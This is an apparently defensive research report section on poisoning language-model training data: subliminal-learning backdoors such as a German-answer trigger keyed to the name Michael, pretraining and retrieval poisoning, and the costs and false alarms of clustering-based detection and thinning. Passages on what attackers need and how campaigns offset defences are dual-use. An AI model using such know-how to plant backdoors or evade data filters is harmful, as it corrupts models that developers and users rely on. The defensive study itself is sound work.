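A developer might test a suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed how this test could miss a backdoor. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user named Michael. Qwen3-8B, an open model, never answered in German after training on these lists alone. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

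In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists show that it isn't the task. The team's simplified model expresses this as

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here L is the strength of the backdoor, nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is 1 if the clean examples are the same kind as the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking German to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean lists.

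The team tested only fine-tuning, on small models. The attack also needed clean data that resembled the poison. When the team replaced the number lists with general instruction data, the German answers fell to zero. A web corpus contains nearly every kind of text, so it could include similar clean data by accident, but nobody has tested this in pretraining. The poisoned examples do share a trigger, the name Michael, which a search for common features could find if it were rarer.

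### What an outsider would need

Someone who only publishes web pages would struggle to use most of these attacks. Phantom Transfer's effect depended on the poison's share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. No publisher could supply 40% of a pretraining corpus, and there is no evidence that the attack works when the poison makes up 0.001%.

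The poisoned passages in *Winter Soldier* need to make up only a tiny share of the training data, but an attacker needs a model trained similarly to the target to make them, and must know the target's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer requirement is not absolute, since a 360-million-parameter target with a different tokenizer still had 59% of the response tokens among its top 20 predictions.

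Subliminal learning also tends to be weaker between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small models on number lists written by a model with a favourite animal in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference for that animal than any control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, only 19% did, typically by less than one point. Phantom Transfer did cross from Google's models to OpenAI's, but with a fully poisoned dataset.

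*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes an attacker who is much closer to a web publisher and knows nothing about the model's design, its tokenizer or the rest of its data. The poisoned documents covered 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles, but they did share a message, because they all contained the same command.

Draganov and colleagues suggest that their attack relies on associations that models have already learned between a subject and subtle habits of wording, which would be a further problem for the kettle firm. If so, the attack could make a model more favorable to the United Kingdom but not to the Brenlow, which no model has learned about. To teach a model that the kettle exists and boils fast, the firm would need some pages that say so.

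Developers are more exposed through text they generate or obtain themselves. If a company has one model rewrite much of its corpus, that model produces the large share of training text these attacks need, and it may be closely related to the model being trained. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each text and testing that model for unwanted traits, neither of which depends on what the text says.

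### Looking for the effect instead of the message

Other methods look for a hidden trait through its effect on a model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method that searches for a readable prompt that would account for a dataset. In the standard subliminal-learning tests, the method reliably found prompts that named the teacher's trait.

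In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compared the changes in its weights. The skills differ from task to task, but the teacher's hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. When the team amplified this shared change, the model began mentioning its hidden favourite animal in answers about other things. To use this method, a corpus builder would first have to know which documents came from the same source, and they wouldn't know this for an unknown campaign.

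Influence estimates need no such grouping, but they are unreliable here. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) used them to remove the examples responsible for a planted preference in three models. For Qwen2.5-3B, this worked well when the preferred animal was a dog and less well when it was an elephant. For Olmo 3 7B, scores for whole examples were close to useless for every animal except the dog. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending models against backdoors, lists detecting data like Phantom Transfer's among the most important open problems in auditing training data.

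Similarity search therefore can't be expected to find preferences conveyed by how a text is worded, passages chosen for their effect on a model's weights, or harmless facts that together imply something none of them states. It can still find campaigns that have to state a claim for a model to learn it, such as false medical advice or praise for an unknown product. A political campaign that spreads a specific false story also has to state it in the text, but one that promotes a general liking for a well-known leader or country might not have to, if the attacker controlled enough of the data.

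## Combining the signals: what the cases share, what a full search would cost, and false alarms

When a campaign has to state its claim, defenders can search for text that states it. The table compares the methods from the cases so far.

| Method | What it looks for | Needs a known reference | Survives paraphrase | Needs provenance | Run on a training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash deduplication | Shared runs of words | No | No | No | Yes, routinely |
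| Matching against known articles | Runs of words shared with state scripts | Yes | Light edits only | No | Yes, CulturaX |
| Embedding search with a model as judge | Passages that match a known text in meaning | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes, about 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data |
| Semantic deduplication | Pages close to each other in meaning | No | Partly | No | Yes, to save computation |
| Clustering comments and posts | Large groups, or sources with many close matches | No | Yes, if the campaign is large or active | Only to score sources | No |
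| Coordination signals | Accounts or sites that behave improbably alike | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blocklists | Pages from listed domains | Yes | Yes | Domain only | Yes, TildeOpen |
| Checking claims against a knowledge graph | Claims missing from a list of facts | Yes | Probably | No | No, only on models' answers |
| Tracing an answer back | Documents that match or influenced an answer | Yes, the answer | If names or rare words remain | No | Yes |
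| Questioning the trained model | Unexpected preferences | No | Yes | No | No, it tests models |

A defender facing an unknown campaign needs a method that works without a reference. The only such methods that developers have run on training corpora are the two kinds of deduplication, and they ran them only to make the datasets smaller or cleaner.

When investigators showed that a group of texts had a common source, they proved it with evidence from outside the texts: leaked directives for the Chinese scripts, company records for the net neutrality comments, and registration dates and source code for the Pravda network.

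### A combined search

A corpus builder could combine these methods into a search with five steps. Nobody seems to have run all five on a pretraining corpus.

1. Software splits every page into passages and embeds them. Researchers have done this for 260GB of Olmo 3's data and for hundreds of millions of news passages.
2. An algorithm finds dense groups, meaning sets of passages that are unusually close to each other. Researchers have tested this on small databases with planted documents, but on training corpora developers have used it only for deduplication.
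3. A language model writes down the claim that each group shares, and a classifier separates passages that support it from those that oppose it. Researchers have tested this on news.
4. Software checks whether the sites in a group share hosting, registration dates, rare links or publication times. Investigators have done this by hand for single networks, and researchers have tested similar signals on social media accounts. That it would work automatically on millions of groups of web pages is an inference.
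5. People review the groups that remain. Reviewers have confirmed individual campaigns, but how accurate they would be on a long list of suspects is unknown.

The news-tracking system that Hanley and colleagues described in 2025 comes closest to a working version. It covers the first three steps and uses publication dates for part of the fourth. The system embedded 428 million passages and grouped them into stories. In a check of 30 groups, 99.3% of the passages belonged to their group's story.

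To label a group, the system picks out the words that are most typical of it, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

score = ln( P(word in group) / P(word in corpus) )

If "descaling" made up 0.4% of the words in a group and 0.0004% of the words in the whole corpus, the ratio would be 1,000 and the score would be 6.9. A common word such as "the" has a ratio near 1 and a score near 0. Llama 3 then writes a short summary of the group. A reviewer could probably tell from the keywords and the summary that the kettle pages praise the Brenlow.

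### How well dense groups separate planted text from innocent text

The best tests of the second step use retrieval databases, the collections that a chatbot searches while answering. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, planted documents in six such databases. In one of the attacks, five documents per question were meant to make the chatbot give a chosen wrong answer. Their method links each document to its ten closest neighbours, then keeps only the links whose similarity is above

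threshold = μ + 2.5 × σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the links' similarities. If the mean were 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.08, the threshold would be 0.80. The threshold comes from the database, so the defender doesn't have to guess a value for each embedding model. The method flags any set of at least three documents that are all linked to each other.

The method flagged about 1.9% of innocent documents on average, and 4.0% in the worst database. It missed between 0% and 34% of the planted documents, depending on the attack. Two detectors that read one document at a time did worse. One flagged 27.9% of innocent documents, and the other missed 98.4% of the planted ones in the attack with five documents per question.

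One database held 2.68 million clean documents and 500 planted ones. Jin and colleagues correctly flagged about 452 of the planted documents but also flagged about 48,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged documents had been planted.

Planted documents tend to cluster together. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports that in 862 of 900 tests, a clustering algorithm put all the poisoned documents a chatbot had retrieved into one group. But innocent documents form groups too. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, had a language model write three passages for each question that supported the same wrong answer in different words. They scored the densest group among the five passages the chatbot retrieved. With seven embedding models, the score separated poisoned from clean results with an accuracy of only 0.66 to 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing. At a threshold that flagged 10%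 of clean questions, it flagged 51% of poisoned ones.

The five passages in that test were all retrieved for the same question, so the innocent ones were also about the same subject. A corpus builder would often face the same situation, since the Brenlow pages would be mixed in with pages about other kettles. But a campaign with 26 surviving pages provides more evidence than one with three. A defender therefore can't assume that either test's false-alarm rate would hold for a web corpus.

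### What a full search would cost

Embedding the corpus is the easiest cost to estimate. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about 384 GPU-hours to embed their 260GB. At the same rate, a 60TB corpus would take

384 × 60,000 / 260 ≈ 89,000 GPU-hours

That is less than four days on 1,000 GPUs, or about $220,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. Such a corpus would hold around 14 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Olmo 3's main training stage used.

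Developers have already used similar amounts of computing time to label web text. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, describes a corpus of 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens. A model with half a billion parameters labelled every document by subject, page type and quality. This took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on 512 AMD chips. Per token, the labelling took only about 40% fewer GPU-hours than the embedding would, although the labelling model was a sixteenth the size of the embedding model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the chips differ and a labelling model also has to write out its labels.

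*Organize the Web* (2025) calls it "extremely expensive" to label a web-scale corpus with a large language model. Its researchers had large models label about a million examples, trained a 140-million-parameter classifier on those labels, and used it to label 200 billion tokens. A defender could save compute in a similar way by embedding everything with a small model and re-examining only the suspicious groups with a larger one. But the larger model would miss any campaign whose pages the small model failed to group.

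Embedding the text would take little compute compared with training. Tilde used about 1.5 million GPU-hours to train TildeOpen on 2 trillion tokens. Embedding that much text would take roughly 13,000 GPU-hours, about 1% as many, though the two figures are for different chips.

The compute needed to group the embeddings is harder to estimate. Hanley and colleagues needed the equivalent of 12 days on one A100 GPU, or 288 GPU-hours, to cluster 428 million passages. If a 60TB corpus were split as finely as the Olmo 3 data, it would have about 81 billion passages, 189 times as many. If compute grew in proportion, clustering them would take about 54,000 GPU-hours. But Hanley and colleagues' algorithm compares passages with the centre of every group, and a larger corpus also has more groups. If the number of groups grew as fast as the number of passages, compute would grow with the square of the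 corpus size, to about 10 million GPU-hours, which is several times what was used to train TildeOpen.

A defender would therefore have to use an approximate method. Meituan semantically deduplicated 7.97 billion documents, so grouping billions of items is practical, at least when the items are whole documents rather than passages.

Storing 81 billion embeddings would also take about 660TB if each had 4,096 two-byte numbers. Compressing each embedding to 64 bytes would reduce this to about 5TB but make small differences in meaning harder to detect.

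Reading the groups takes little compute by comparison. In the news study, a small model made 96.3 million judgements about whether a passage was for or against its subject, using the equivalent of 15 A100-days. At that speed, one such judgement for each of 100 million groups would take under 400 GPU-hours. A full summary of each group would take more.

### A hundred million groups

The number of groups a search would find is a guess. The news study found one story for every 2,900 passages or so, and at that rate 81 billion passages would contain 28 million groups. The web is more varied than the news, so 100 million is a reasonable round number.

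Suppose that the detector flags only 0.1% of innocent groups. It would still flag 100,000 of them. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about nine people working for a year. The share of flagged groups that are real campaigns is

precision = r × C / (r × C + f × G)

Here C is the number of campaigns, r is the share of them that the detector catches, G is the number of innocent groups, and f is the false-alarm rate. With 100 campaigns, a 90% catch rate and 100,000 false alarms, precision is 90 / 100,090, so reviewers would find one campaign for about every 1,100 groups they read.

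The check for common origin could make the list manageable. If 1% of the flagged innocent groups passed it, 1,000 would remain. If 90% of the real campaigns also passed, reviewers would find 81 campaigns among 1,081 groups, or about one in 13. But this calculation assumes that innocent groups with similar text are no more likely than others to share an owner. Newspaper chains, franchises and shops with several sites have both similar text and a shared owner, so the true number of false alarms would be higher.

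Many of the innocent groups would be news stories. Nicholls and Bright (2018), in *Understanding news story chains using information retrieval and network clustering techniques*, found that more than half of UK news production belonged to stories with several connected articles. In the later study of news sites, 87% of the 146,212 stories appeared both on sites rated reliable and on sites with mixed ratings. A defender could recognise much of this material by site names and dates, since a news story usually appears on many established sites within days.

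Product text is harder to exclude because commercial campaigns imitate it. Shops that sell the same kettle all describe the same features, often by rewording the maker's description. Semantic deduplication has found a cluster of shoe advertisements and huge groups of nearly identical calculators, but there seems to be no good estimate of how much of the web is reworded product text.

Machine-written pages add to both kinds of group. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases and estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

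The least-linked sites had the highest share of machine writing, at 27.5%, compared with 11.6% for the most-linked ones. They include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, such as a dog-walking service and a roofing contractor. The kettle firm's new blogs would also have few links, so signs of machine writing would be least useful for telling them apart from honest sites with similarly few links. Such signs are even less useful in other languages. One detector that Visokay and colleagues used on English pages caught only 15% of the machine-written text in a multilingual test.

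Developers also create innocent groups themselves. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that developers now often reword the same text at scale to produce training data. This takes little compute. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic corpus that took about 6,145 H100 GPU-hours to produce. These groups are the easiest to recognise, because the developer can record which document each rewording came from and count all versions of that document as one source.

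Shortening the list with stricter quality filters would be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 pages of genuine technical documentation through FineWeb's pipeline, which kept 0.3% of them. The pipeline kept 1.6% of Poison Fountain's faulty text in the same style. C4's pipeline kept about half of each.

### Keep, thin or remove

A corpus builder who can't establish intent still has to decide what to do with a suspicious group of pages. The table applies several rules to two campaigns, to the 62,911 articles about the US Republican primary that Hanley and colleagues found on reliable news sites, and to an invented dispute in which 50 pages contradict 10,000 correct ones. It assumes that the search groups the pages perfectly and puts each side of the dispute in its own group.

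| Rule for each group | Campaign of 250 pages | Campaign of 2,500 pages | Articles on the primary | False share of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 250 | 2,500 | 62,911 | 0.5% |
| Keep one page | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Keep at most 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33% |
| Keep 40% | 100 | 1,000 | 25,164 | 0.5% |
| Keep the square root | 16 | 50 | 251 | 7% |
| Remove the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | No pages left |

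Thinning can stop an attack even if nobody learns who was behind it. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not, so cutting the 250 to 100 would have stopped the attack without the defender knowing the trigger or whether the documents were malicious. The search would still have had to group the documents, which would have been difficult because they were gibberish with little meaning to compare.

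An attacker can offset proportional thinning by running a larger campaign. If the defender keeps 40% of each group, a campaign 2.5 times as large still delivers 250 documents. Giving pages a lower weight in training, so that the model sees them less often, has much the same weakness. A fixed cap does not depend on the campaign's size, but it applies to each group separately. If the search split one campaign into three groups, a cap of 100 would let through 300 pages.

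Thinning may also do less against planted preferences than against backdoors. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, cutting the highest dose tenfold hardly changed the shift in preferences measured before chat training, and cutting it a hundredfold removed less than half of the shift. A defender might therefore have to remove far more than 60% of a group to have much effect. The benefit for a finished chatbot is unclear, because chat training itself removed most of the shift.

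Deduplication already keeps one page from each group, but this works badly in retrieval. Li, Guo and Xu found that the planted answer appeared in 57.6% of attacked cases without a defence and in 16.7% when they deleted the whole dense group. When they tried to recover useful evidence, either by keeping one central passage from the group or by filling the gaps with lower-ranked passages, the figure rose to between 45% and 49%. One passage can mislead a chatbot that reads five, but a single page in pretraining is one of billions, and the failure with 100 documents suggests that it would usually have little effect.

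Deleting whole groups can remove a lot of honest information. In the same experiment, it cut the chatbot's accuracy on clean questions from 32.8% to 19.2%. For 80% of the questions where accuracy suffered, the deleted group contained the only passages supporting the right answer. Near-duplicates accounted for just 1% of the losses, so the deleted passages were not spare copies. Jin and colleagues found almost no loss, but they deleted only about 2% of a large database, where other documents usually contained the same facts. In the retrieval experiment, the method deleted about half of the five passages available to the chatbot.

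The last column of the table shows the main danger of capping repetition. People often repeat a claim because it is true. If 10,000 pages give the right height for a mountain and 50 give a wrong one, a cap of 100 raises the share of wrong pages from 0.5% to 33%. A model's beliefs may depend on that share, in which case the cap would make the model more likely to learn the wrong height. Proportional thinning keeps the share the same, but the model still sees the correct claim less often and in fewer wordings, and the *Hubble* experiments suggest that varied wording helps models learn facts.

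The harm would probably be greatest for moderately popular facts. A model will learn the height of Mount Everest whether 100 pages or 10,000 state it, but it may already have trouble learning the side effects of an uncommon drug that 200 legitimate pages describe.

Counting owners instead of pages would protect true claims better. The kettle firm's 300 pages would count as one source if the defender could connect its 80 sites, while 300 reviews by unrelated customers would count as 300. Each agency report would count once no matter how many newspapers printed it, which would lose little information. This rule depends on the fourth step of the search, so it works only if the corpus builder has kept enough provenance data to identify owners.

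A corpus builder could also lower the weight of sources with a poor reputation, but the training data would then change whenever somebody revised a label. In the WorldStateMedia dataset, 58.3% of the 15.7 million English pages from US state media come from outlets labelled as controlled. Li and colleagues, who compiled the dataset, say the figure would have been zero under the 2024 labels. It changed because the State Media Monitor database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled in 2025. A rule based on those labels would also have lowered the weight of millions of the agency's older articles, although their text had not changed.
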